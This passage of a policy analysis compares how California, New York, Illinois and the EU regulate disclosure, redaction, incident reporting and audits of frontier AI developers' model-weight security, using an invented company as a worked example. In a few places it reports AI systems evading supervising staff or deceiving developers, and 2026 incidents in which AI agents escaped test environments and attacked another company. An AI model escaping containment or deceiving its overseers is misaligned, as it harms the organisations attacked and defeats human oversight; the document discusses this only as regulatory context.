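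If the lawyers had deleted the exception, the statement "Two people must approve every access" would have been false, and the company would have risked a penalty for misleading the public about its own framework. It had to leave some sign of the exception or remove the override from its systems so that it could publish the simple rule truthfully. Here the Act gives a developer a reason to fix the fault, because the fix takes an afternoon and the unexplained exception looks bad.

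The last sentence is harder to judge. The company could argue that knowing which controls are untested would help thieves, and a judge might accept that. But the note is probably misleading, because it describes a passage about a cancelled test as being about configuration. Readers who have only the published version can't see this.

The company could avoid these difficulties by leaving the last three sentences out of its framework from the start. The redaction clause governs text that a developer removes from a document, so the company would have nothing to mark, justify or keep. Its framework would show no redactions, but readers would learn less from it than from the redacted version. The Attorney General could object that a single aim does not describe any "practices", but the company could answer that by adding the two-person rule with a phrase such as "in normal operation".

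### What the state receives in confidence

Some information goes to the government but not to the public. The main recipient is the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that prepares for and responds to disasters.

| Information | Who receives it | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and transparency reports | The public | The developer may redact |
| Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company | Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Only staff with a specific need to know; exempt from public-records requests |
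| Reports of critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery | Exempt from public-records requests |
| Reports from employees under the Act's whistleblower rules | Attorney General or a federal authority, or managers inside the company | Exempt from California public-records requests |
| Text that the developer redacted | Nobody outside the company | The developer keeps it for five years |

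The need-to-know rule in section 22757.13(b)(2) applies to the reports on internal use, which the agency must also protect from unauthorised access. The public-records exemption in section 22757.13(f) also covers incident reports and employees' reports. California's constitution requires the legislature to give reasons when it limits public access to government documents, and the legislature found that releasing these reports could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

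The state can share incident reports and employees' reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it must first strongly consider the risks to security and trade secrets. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of incidents each year.

The assessments of internal use that developers file confidentially with the state have little to do with protecting weights. They deal with what a model might do inside the company, such as evading the staff who supervise it. An assessment might mention weights if the developer feared that the model would copy itself elsewhere, but it need not describe how the company guards against burglars, spies or bribed employees. The details that a developer redacts from its public framework therefore don't reach the state through these filings.

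### Thefts that a developer need not report

Under section 22757.11(d)(1), unauthorised access to weights or their removal is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a developer does not have to report a theft of weights to the state on this ground if no one is hurt.

Suppose that a foreign intelligence service copies one of the world's most capable models and uses it to improve its own research, and nobody is hurt. The Act would not require the developer to report the theft, even after discovering it. The Act's other kinds of incident would not cover the theft either, because they concern harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, injury after a loss of control, and models that deceive their own developer.

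If somebody later used the stolen copy to injure people, the theft would become reportable, and the developer would have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. But the developer cannot monitor a stolen copy, so it may never connect the injury with the theft. The annual report on incidents could therefore show no thefts of weights in a year when several occurred.

The Act's whistleblower rules, in section 1107 of the state's Labor Code, use a slightly broader definition, under which a theft of weights also counts if it results in damage to or loss of property. Lawyers could argue about whether copying a file without removing the original is a loss of property. Under the Act, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage or loss.

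The whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents, who probably include the engineers who secure the weights. If one of these engineers has reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking its framework or misleading the public about it, the company may not punish the engineer for telling the Attorney General. In the invented company, the engineer on call could report that the cancelled test appears in the published framework only as "configuration". The Act also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees of an outside security contractor do not have the same protection.

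CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the threshold for reporting as a high bar, which advocates of stricter regulation want to lower. They are mainly concerned about a series of incidents in 2026 in which developers' own AI systems broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. A lower threshold written for those incidents would not necessarily cover theft of weights by people.

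### Could the Attorney General get the unredacted text?

SB 53 requires a developer to keep the text it removed but gives no official the right to read it. According to the California Legislature's summary, SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier, would have required a developer to give the Attorney General access to an unredacted copy of its safety and security protocol. The developer would have had to keep that copy, with records of every revision, for as long as the model was available and five years after that.

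Newsom vetoed the whole bill, so the veto is weak evidence that anyone objected to this rule in particular. SB 1047 also required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and it made legal liability for harm clearer. Several of the largest developers fought it. New York and Illinois wrote laws similar to SB 53 but handled outside access differently.

California's Attorney General has investigative powers that don't depend on SB 53, including the investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents or answers that can come before any lawsuit. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta served one on OpenAI around the beginning of October 2026. He was investigating several cybersecurity incidents, including a July attack in which OpenAI's AI agents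 escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software.

About six weeks later, the state sued OpenAI. The complaint accuses the company of answering the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The state told the court that OpenAI's lack of transparency had left the extent of its violations unknown, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

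OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. No court has ruled on the complaint's allegations.

Even so, the case suggests that general powers only partly fill the gap in SB 53. A subpoena could reach the text that a developer has removed, and the duty to keep that text for five years makes it more likely to still exist. But an investigator needs a reason to start, and a page about weight security that reads smoothly after redaction doesn't provide one. The OpenAI investigation followed an attack known across the industry, whereas a theft of weights may leave no public trace. If the complaint is accurate, a company can also respond to a subpoena with redacted documents,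 and the state then has to argue about them for weeks or go to court.

The lawsuit also gives some idea of the penalties available outside the Act. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, and is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. That is far below the $1 million maximum in SB 53, though the total could still be large if a court counted many violations. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter more than the penalties.

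### The criticism that nobody checks

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued shortly after the Act passed that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance". The advocacy group expected enforcement to rely on news reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. News reports are less useful than usual for weight security because journalists cannot see the defences, so the Attorney General would depend mainly on employees for information.

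An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030. Legislators removed that requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, predicted in February 2026 that audits could return under the next governor. He also thought it too early to judge a law that had been in force for a month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

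Defenders of SB 53 can point to the evidence it is meant to produce. Ziosi and her co-authors describe a dilemma in which legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. The Act is meant to ease this dilemma by requiring companies to disclose how they manage risk, so that government bodies can verify their claims. The co-authors call the Act a critical first step, and add that California must strengthen its means of assessment and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

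This defence is fairly persuasive for dangerous capabilities, on which large developers must publish assessment results each time they release a new model, but it is weaker for weight security. A developer does not have to report a theft that injured nobody, and officials have no routine way to check whether its actual defences match its framework. After five years of the Act, legislators might know little more than they do now about whether frontier developers' weights are safe.

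The Carnegie report's contributors have first-hand knowledge of the subject, and some have a stake in it. Singer was a lead writer of the California Report, and Cuéllar was one of its leaders. Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic, another co-author to the Office of Emergency Services, and one of the report's advisers to OpenAI. Their judgement that the Act is a sound beginning is partly a judgement on their own work, though that does not make their argument wrong.

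### Outside verification: SB 813 and AB 1405

Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes two laws on who may audit AI systems, which Newsom signed in September 2026. Under AB 1405, from 1 January 2029, only auditors registered with the state may audit the internal controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. SB 813 creates a second, voluntary tier of "independent verification organisations" with state credentials.

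SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so checking whether staff follow the two-person rule would seem to be an audit of this kind. An auditor with access to the company's systems could also compare the redacted framework with the original. AB 1405 has fairly strict independence rules. For example, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign an audit to anyone who was responsible for its subject at the company within the past year.

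Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, so the invented company that cancelled its outside test to save money would remain free to do so. A company may still want an audit, because under one of the laws it can help reduce the company's liability for harm. But that incentive is strongest for companies that expect a good result.

Registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, twice as long as SB 53 requires developers to keep redacted text. This helps anyone who later needs to reconstruct what an auditor knew, but it also means that a detailed account of how a developer protects its weights, perhaps including weaknesses, could remain on a much smaller firm's servers for a decade.

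### The proposals of November 2026

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued an executive order to speed them up. State officials must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the auditors' registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The order also asked for advice on more ambitious measures. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, these included placing a verification organisation inside each frontier developer and having outsiders verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that SB 53 requires.

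The resulting recommendations appeared in mid-November 2026. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state, instead of the companies, would set baseline standards for all AI companies, which would have to undergo independent testing throughout training and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026) reports that the standards would cover security as well as safety and transparency. It also reports that the verification organisations would need a licence and have to give state regulators unredacted findings.

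Under these proposals, a state standard for protecting model weights would stop companies from complying simply by promising little. Regulators would also get information that they now have to seek with a subpoena, although an auditor's findings are not the same as the framework's redacted text. A finding such as "the two-person rule fails during outages" would give regulators what they need for enforcement without naming the engineers or the login service. It would also interest a thief, so regulators would need to guard it carefully.

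An auditor may also be reluctant to write such a sentence about a client. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with companies so that they keep working together. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes him and describes two of the proposed remedies. The state could revoke the licences of auditors who lose their independence, and officials could assign auditors instead of letting companies choose their own.

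The experts also proposed protecting contractors and former employees who report problems, requiring companies to report more kinds of incidents, and cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The shorter deadline would not affect the reporting of weight theft unless the legislature also removed the condition that somebody has died or been injured. All these recommendations need legislation, and members could introduce bills from 7 December 2026.

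## New York and Illinois: unredacted copies for the state and independent audits

In June 2025, about three months before Newsom signed California's SB 53, New York's legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It would have let the Attorney General read the passages that a developer had cut from its published safety document, which California's officials cannot do. Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed this right. Two months later, Illinois passed a law that uses a private auditor instead.

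### The New York bill of June 2025

The bill applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to the text of *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation. Each company had to write a "safety and security protocol", the counterpart of California's framework, that described reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorised access to its models, including by "sophisticated actors". This requirement covered every frontier model within the company's control, so it would have avoided the dispute that may arise in California over whether the weights behind a public chatbot count as "unreleased".

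The company had to publish the protocol with "appropriate redactions" and send the same redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. If these officials asked, it had to give them access to the protocol "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law". The state would therefore not have automatically held full details of every developer's defences, which would have been useful to a thief. Officials might have asked for access only after becoming suspicious, but they would not have needed a subpoena.

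The bill would have let a developer redact text to protect public safety, trade secrets, or the privacy of employees or customers, or because the law required confidentiality. Cybersecurity was not a separate ground, so a company that wanted to hide its login system would have had to justify the redaction as protecting a trade secret or public safety. Developers would not have had to explain their redactions, but the Attorney General could have checked them. The bill would also have prohibited companies from knowingly making materially misleading omissions in these documents, which might have applied to the invented company that dropped a sentence about its cancelled security test.

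The bill gave less protection to copies that officials took away. It had no public-records exemption, so if a journalist, or an attacker posing as one, had requested a copy, the state would have had to rely on the general exceptions in New York's public-records law.

### What Hochul changed, and why

Industry groups opposed both the New York and California bills, according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). Ha's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025) reports that Hochul proposed scaling back the New York bill after lobbying from the technology industry. She signed the original bill in December 2025 in return for a promise that legislators would make her changes the following year. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy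 Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). That order may have made a common front with California more attractive.

Hochul wrote in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the memorandum and reports that the amendments met her concerns by aligning the law with California's. Her complaint fits some parts of the bill well, such as its ban on deploying a model that creates an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but not the rule on unredacted copies, which specified who could see the document and which redactions could remain. Her stated reason does not single out that rule. It may have been dropped because a company objected, or simply because the negotiators adopted California's text as their template.

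The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares the parts most relevant to model weights.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security measures to describe | Protections for all frontier models the developer controls | Practices that secure "unreleased model weights" |
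| Grounds for redaction | Public safety, trade secrets, privacy, legal confidentiality | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with law |
| Explanation of each cut | None | Its character and justification, as far as the concerns behind it permit |
| State's access to the removed text | On request, unless federal law forbids it | No right of access |
| How long the developer keeps the full text | As long as the model is deployed, plus five years | Five years |
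| Theft of weights | Reportable if it gives evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The change shown in the row on theft may matter more than the lost right of access. Both versions give a developer 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Under the June text, a developer that discovered a foreign intelligence service copying the weights of a highly capable model would probably have had to tell the state within that time. Under the final text, it has to report the theft only if somebody is hurt, so the shorter deadline does little for weight security.

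The final text is also unclear about when the 72 hours begin. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred "or" of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has. The more natural reading is that the period starts at whichever comes first, but a company could argue that it may wait for its own investigators to reach a determination, which can take weeks. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

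New York kept a small difference from California in what a framework must contain. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the security of its weights, whereas New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same matter. The frameworks cover the same ten topics, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical, but the words "in detail" make it riskier for a developer to write a vague sentence from the start instead of redacting a precise one. A company that redacts has to mark the cut, justify it and keep the text, so New York's wording could give investigators better records.

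### What the Department of Financial Services receives

A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will administer the law. The office will receive three kinds of filing, none of which has to describe how a company protects its weights.

Every large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with its names, addresses and contact people, and a private company must also list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. The developer must renew the statement every two years. It must also send the office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule. The remaining filings are incident reports, which need only include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident was associated with internal use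 of a model.

Incident reports and the assessments of internal use are exempt from public-records requests. The exemption refers to assessments under section 1421, but the duty to file them is in section 1422, which looks like a drafting error. A court would probably still apply the exemption to them. The office may share reports with other government bodies, where they remain exempt. It must consider sending them to the Attorney General, who alone can sue for the law's main penalties but no longer receives anything directly.

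In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposed sharing such confidential reports between states through an existing platform for financial regulators. He focused on the risks of models that companies run internally before release. Sharing these summaries would be fairly safe for model weights because the summaries contain little about the weights, but the channel would be a much more attractive target for attackers if it carried complete frameworks.

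The office might still receive unredacted frameworks. Section 1429 allows it to consider further reporting requirements, including "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office". The redaction clause covers documents that a developer "publishes", so a framework sent privately to the office would arguably have to be complete. A regulation could therefore restore much of what the legislature removed. But the public-records exemption does not mention frameworks, so the office would again have to rely on general exceptions to keep the redacted passages secret. It would be sensible to settle that point before asking for the frameworks.

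For now, state researchers will work from the published text, so on weight security they would see the same redacted version as any attacker. In November 2026 Hochul launched a testing centre at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists from across the state, because "the stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word". Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the centre will help the new office review the safety frameworks "submitted by companies", but the Act only requires companies to publish them.

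New York also lacks a substitute that California has in SB 53, which protects employees who tell the Attorney General that a framework is misleading. The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules of its own, so engineers in New York who report that the two-person rule fails during outages have to rely on general employment law.

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state with such duties for large developers, and as going significantly further than the others by requiring an annual independent audit. Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

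The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes the framework in almost the same words as SB 53, including the paragraph on "unreleased model weights", and allows redactions on the same grounds. Like New York, it requires incident reports within 72 hours, and these go to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The 72 hours begin when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, and the Act does not include New York's alternative trigger. A theft of weights that injures nobody is not reportable in Illinois either.

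The audit must determine whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the Act, which contains nearly all of its requirements except incident reporting. The auditor checks whether the company has published a proper framework, whether its staff follow it, and whether the company has made false statements about it. The redaction clause is in the same section, so the auditor must also consider whether each redaction was "necessary", a task no outsider has in California or New York.

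The developer must give the auditor all "reasonably necessary" materials, including the unredacted versions of everything it has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking, copying and removing documents. These restrictions address the danger RAND identified in less secure copies and outside vendors, since a thief who broke into the auditor's network would find little. They also make the auditor's conclusions harder to check, because the evidence stays with the company being audited. California's registered auditors will have to keep their supporting documents for ten years, but section 10 of the Illinois Act sets no such period for the auditor.

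If a company publishes its defences, anyone can assess them, including potential thieves, while confidential filing lets only officials do so. With an audit, a few private specialists see the details and everyone else gets only their conclusion. The state doesn't have to store sensitive information, but both it and the public have to trust auditors the company chose.

Illinois, surprisingly, lets developers redact audit reports even when the state requests access to them. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a "high-level summary" and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the emergency management agency. Either may then request access to the report, but "subject to the redactions permitted" by the general clause. New York's June 2025 bill also required developers to publish a redacted copy, send it to the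 state and grant access on request, but only federal law could justify withholding anything at that last step. Illinois legislators kept the right to request access, but allowing redactions there removes most of its effect.

The Attorney General could still argue from the word "necessary" that the copy officials see on request should have fewer redactions than the public one. Hiding a weak control from the public may be necessary for cybersecurity, but hiding it from an official who must keep it secret probably isn't. The Act lends this argument some support by exempting any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the state from public-records requests, which suggests that legislators expected the state to receive some. No court has considered the question, and a developer could reply that documents also leak from state agencies.

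Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Act as a shift from self-reported disclosure to independent verification. That is a fair description of the auditor's own work, but the state learns the result from a document the developer has edited. Section 10 does not require the auditor to tell officials about a serious problem, and the confidentiality requirements a developer may impose have no stated exception for such a warning.

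### What the auditor checks the company against

The Illinois law requires an audit of whether the company complies with its own documents and commitments, along with an assessment of its internal controls. This is narrower than the "independent inspections of AI systems" that the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* reported the law enables. An auditor could try to break in, as RAND recommends, if the company agreed, but can also meet the law's requirements by reading policies, interviewing managers and sampling records.

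The auditor also has no external standard for how well a company should protect its weights. If a developer promises only to defend them "appropriately", the auditor can hardly find a breach. A developer with ten precise rules could therefore receive a worse report than one with no rules, even if its weights were much safer. This weakens audits as a remedy for vague frameworks, since they could encourage developers to be vaguer. The list of required contents might reduce this effect slightly, because an auditor could conclude that a framework stating only an aim does not describe any "practices" and record that as a deviation.

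An audit of the invented company with the two-person rule shows the difference between compliance and security. Suppose the auditor reviews the access records for 2028. The left column lists two findings from the full report, and the other columns show what the company might release.

| Full report, which the company keeps | Redacted report, for the state and the public | Company's summary |
|---|---|---|
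| The framework lets the engineer on call open the weights alone during an outage. This happened six times. | The framework lets [removed]. This happened six times. | The auditor found that we substantially complied with our framework. |
| The engineer also opened the weights alone twice when there was no outage. The override tool does not check for one. | The engineer also opened the weights [removed] twice. [removed] | The auditor recommended improvements to our access controls. |

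The six occasions during outages are not deviations, because the complete framework allows them. The auditor could criticise the exception as reckless in the detailed assessment of internal controls that the Act also requires, but that would not make it a breach, so a company can pass the compliance audit despite a serious security weakness. The two other occasions breach the framework. The auditor must describe and explain material deviations and recommend improvements to the company's compliance procedures, and the company would then have to decide how much of this to release.

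The 30 days before publication are rather like the delay in coordinated disclosure of software flaws. The company could fix the override tool in an afternoon and then publish both sentences in full, since they would describe a fault that no longer existed. If it didn't fix the tool, it could legitimately cut the last sentence, because a thief could use that information. The deadline therefore gives a company some reason to repair quick faults and report them openly, but it doesn't help with a weak wall, which would still be weak a month later.

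### Who pays, and who is competent

The Illinois Act lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the results. A company that dislikes a finding can't withhold the fee, but it can hire a different firm the next year, so auditors may have a reason to soften their findings. Newsom's advisers proposed that officials assign auditors instead. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the rule disqualifies a firm that also sells consulting to the developer or builds its own products on the developer's models.

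The audit report must describe the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest and disclose any conflicts among its staff, but the public will see this only if the developer leaves it in the published copy. The report must also list everyone who worked on the audit. Because these people have seen the complete documents, a spy service would be interested in their names, and the developer would have a stronger reason than usual to redact them.

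The competence requirement is a poor match for weight security. An auditor must have experience "employing or contracting with" people who have technical expertise in "the safety of frontier models". In this field, safety work usually means studying what a model might do, such as whether it gives useful help with a biological weapon. Someone can do that well without knowing how to spot a badly configured server or a bribed administrator. A firm could also meet the requirement with one suitable contractor, and the Act has no register of approved auditors like the one California plans for 2029.

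The invented figures for the two-person rule show roughly how much an auditor's competence matters. In that example, publishing the rule no longer improved security on balance once a private auditor had a 25 per cent chance of forcing the repair. If the company fixes four out of five faults that the auditor reports, the auditor has to find a given fault about 31 per cent of the time to reach that threshold. An auditor who finds it 10 per cent of the time forces a repair in only 8 per cent of cases, so public scrutiny would still add a good deal. An audit is therefore a reason to publish less only if the auditor is good at finding security faults, and the Act does little to ensure that.

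Readers can get some evidence on this from the report itself, because the auditor must describe its methods and the nature of the information it reviewed. An auditor that examined a year of access records and tried the override has done a more thorough check than one that read the framework and interviewed two managers. Publishing which of these the auditor did would help a thief very little. If companies leave this description unredacted, it may be the most useful part of the published report, more useful than the word "substantially" in the conclusion.

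A company that skips the audit risks a penalty. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, an earlier version of the Act, set it at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which a company with over $500 million in revenue could afford. Legal trouble in other states may matter more. A large developer will probably publish one framework to satisfy all three states, and California and New York can both penalise a company that breaks its own framework. An Illinois report that records two breaches of the access rule would give their attorneys general a reason to investigate that the redacted framework alone does not.

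## The European Union: full reports to the regulator, summaries to the public

In the European Union, developers that have signed a voluntary code give the regulator, the AI Office, a complete account of how they protect their model weights. They may limit what they publish to a summary or, in some cases, publish nothing. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and can evaluate models, demand information and apply sanctions. Officials in California, New York and Illinois, by contrast, generally see the same redacted text about weight security as the public.

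### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its strictest rules for model developers cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could do harm across the European market. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to a European Commission question-and-answer document, developers of these models must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. They must also give the AI Office technical documentation if it asks. The Act does not specify what counts as adequate cybersecurity.

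The Code of Practice of July 2025 fills in much of that detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out ten commitments on safety and security in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, and caution that keeping them does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would have if they demonstrated compliance another way.

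The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, though the Commission notes that new signatures can take time to appear. Many of the 21 will not have to file a security report, because the safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with models in the top category.

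A company that does not sign the Code still has to obey the Act. For the chapters that xAI did not sign, the Commission expects it to demonstrate compliance through "alternative adequate means". The same logic applies to Meta on security, so Meta would have to convince the AI Office with its own evidence that its protections are adequate. The Code does not require Meta to submit its framework, so the office may have to ask for it. In 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Safety and Security chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models, so officials will probably use it to judge non-signatories too.

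### What the AI Office receives

Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, the Code's name for a frontier AI framework. Under Measure 1.4, the signatory must give the AI Office unredacted access to the framework, and to every update, within five business days of final approval. The framework need only describe security measures at a high level. The details go in a second document, the Safety and Security Model Report, which is due by the time the signatory places a model on the EU market.

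Measure 6.1 requires a "Security Goal", a statement of which attackers the company intends to stop. This is the aim in the scheme of four levels of detail. California lets a developer choose any aim, but the Code sets a minimum. The goal must cover insiders and "non-state external threats", which Samwald and colleagues define as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. This definition is almost identical to RAND's third category of attacker, with the budget converted into euros. The goal must also cover "other expected threat actors". For the most capable models, that ought to mean state intelligence services, but the developer makes that judgement first.

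An appendix lists the controls that signatories should use to meet the goal. The controls for model weights, which the Code calls parameters, include a register of every device that stores a copy, alerts when somebody copies the weights to an unmanaged device, encryption with at least 256-bit security, and a review of access permissions at least every six months. The appendix also lists background checks, limits on how much data can leave the systems that use the weights, and tests of employees' integrity. A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

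The appendix is public, so a signatory doesn't have to publish anything for people to see which controls it has promised to use or match. Thieves can read the appendix too, but it does not name a company's suppliers, staff or buildings. In effect, the aims and controls are public for the whole industry and companies report their implementation to the regulator, which seems a sensible division.

The Code requires signatories to protect a model's weights until they release them for download or securely delete them, so it covers a chatbot that the public uses through a website. It is unclear whether California's phrase "unreleased model weights" covers such a chatbot. The Code exempts models that are less capable than at least one freely downloadable model.

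Measure 7.3, point 3, requires the Model Report to describe four things:

- the Security Goal;
- all the security measures in place;
- how these measures meet the goal, including how far they align with standards or guidance such as RAND's report;
- where the developer has departed from the listed measures, and why its alternative achieves the same objective.

The last item is probably the most sensitive. An attacker who knows the public list would want to know where a company departs from it, but the AI Office needs the same information to judge whether the company's defences are good enough.

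Measure 7.4 also requires the developer to include any available reports from outside security reviews. Under Measure 7.7, the office gets the whole Model Report "without redactions, unless they are required by national security laws". Because the exception is not limited to European laws, an American developer could withhold from the office any part of its defences that the United States had classified.

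The invented company from the earlier sections might tell its two audiences the following.

| Fact about the company | What the AI Office would read | What a public summary might contain |
|---|---|---|
| It plans to stop criminal groups | The complete Security Goal | "We protect our weights against criminal groups and insiders." |
| Two people approve every access, except during an outage | The rule and the exception | "We restrict access to our weights." |
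| Requests go through a named supplier's login service to eight engineers | The procedure, probably with the supplier's name | Nothing |
| It cancelled this year's outside test | Possibly a justification | Nothing |

The last row is uncertain because the Code calls for regular outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate". The company could decide that its own experts were good enough and that it had nothing to justify.

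The regulator may not learn about known weaknesses either. The Model Report must describe the limitations of safety measures, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the corresponding requirement for security measures does not mention limitations. If the company's override tool let an engineer skip the second approval at any time, the AI Office might learn of the fault only from an outside review, which the developer has to share only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. As in California, a document without redactions can also be vague, though officials in Brussels can ask follow-up questions.

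Another weakness is that officials may not learn how a company protects a model's weights until three weeks after the model goes on sale. The AI Office can accept the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it considers the developer to be acting in good faith. In an interim report, the developer explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable, but it need not describe its security measures. A model that the company uses only internally may have no Model Report, although its weights might be even more valuable to a thief.

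### What the public receives

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Signatories may remove anything that would weaken their safety or security measures or reveal sensitive commercial information. A published summary of a Model Report must include a high-level description of the security measures. Signatories need not publish a summary for a model that is no riskier than one they have already assessed.

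The default is therefore the reverse of California's, where the public gets the framework and officials have no right to the redacted text. Under the Code, officials receive the full text, and the public receives a summary only if it serves a purpose. The developer initially decides whether it does. A company could argue, with some plausibility, that describing its security measures to the public mitigates no risk.

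The Code also lacks California's requirement to describe and justify each redaction, so a reader of a European summary cannot tell whether the two-person rule had an exception.

People who want more openness can fairly object that the public has to trust the AI Office to be diligent. If officials accepted a poor explanation for a missing control, nobody outside would find out. Bommasani and colleagues' point about governments' limited resources applies to the EU too.

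One reply is that the largest developers have to publish a framework in California anyway, and Europeans can read it. A signatory that broke a promise in that framework could face a penalty in California, whatever its European summary contained. This helps less with developers whose revenue is below California's $500 million threshold. Another reply is that outsiders can't inspect a server room. That may be a reason to withhold how a control is implemented, but it doesn't justify leaving out the control or its aim, which the company's own staff can check.

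### Confidentiality under Article 78

Samwald and colleagues state that the AI Office will treat information it receives under the chapter according to Article 78 of the AI Act. This article requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, public and national security, and the authorities' own investigations. They may request only information that is strictly necessary, and must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it.

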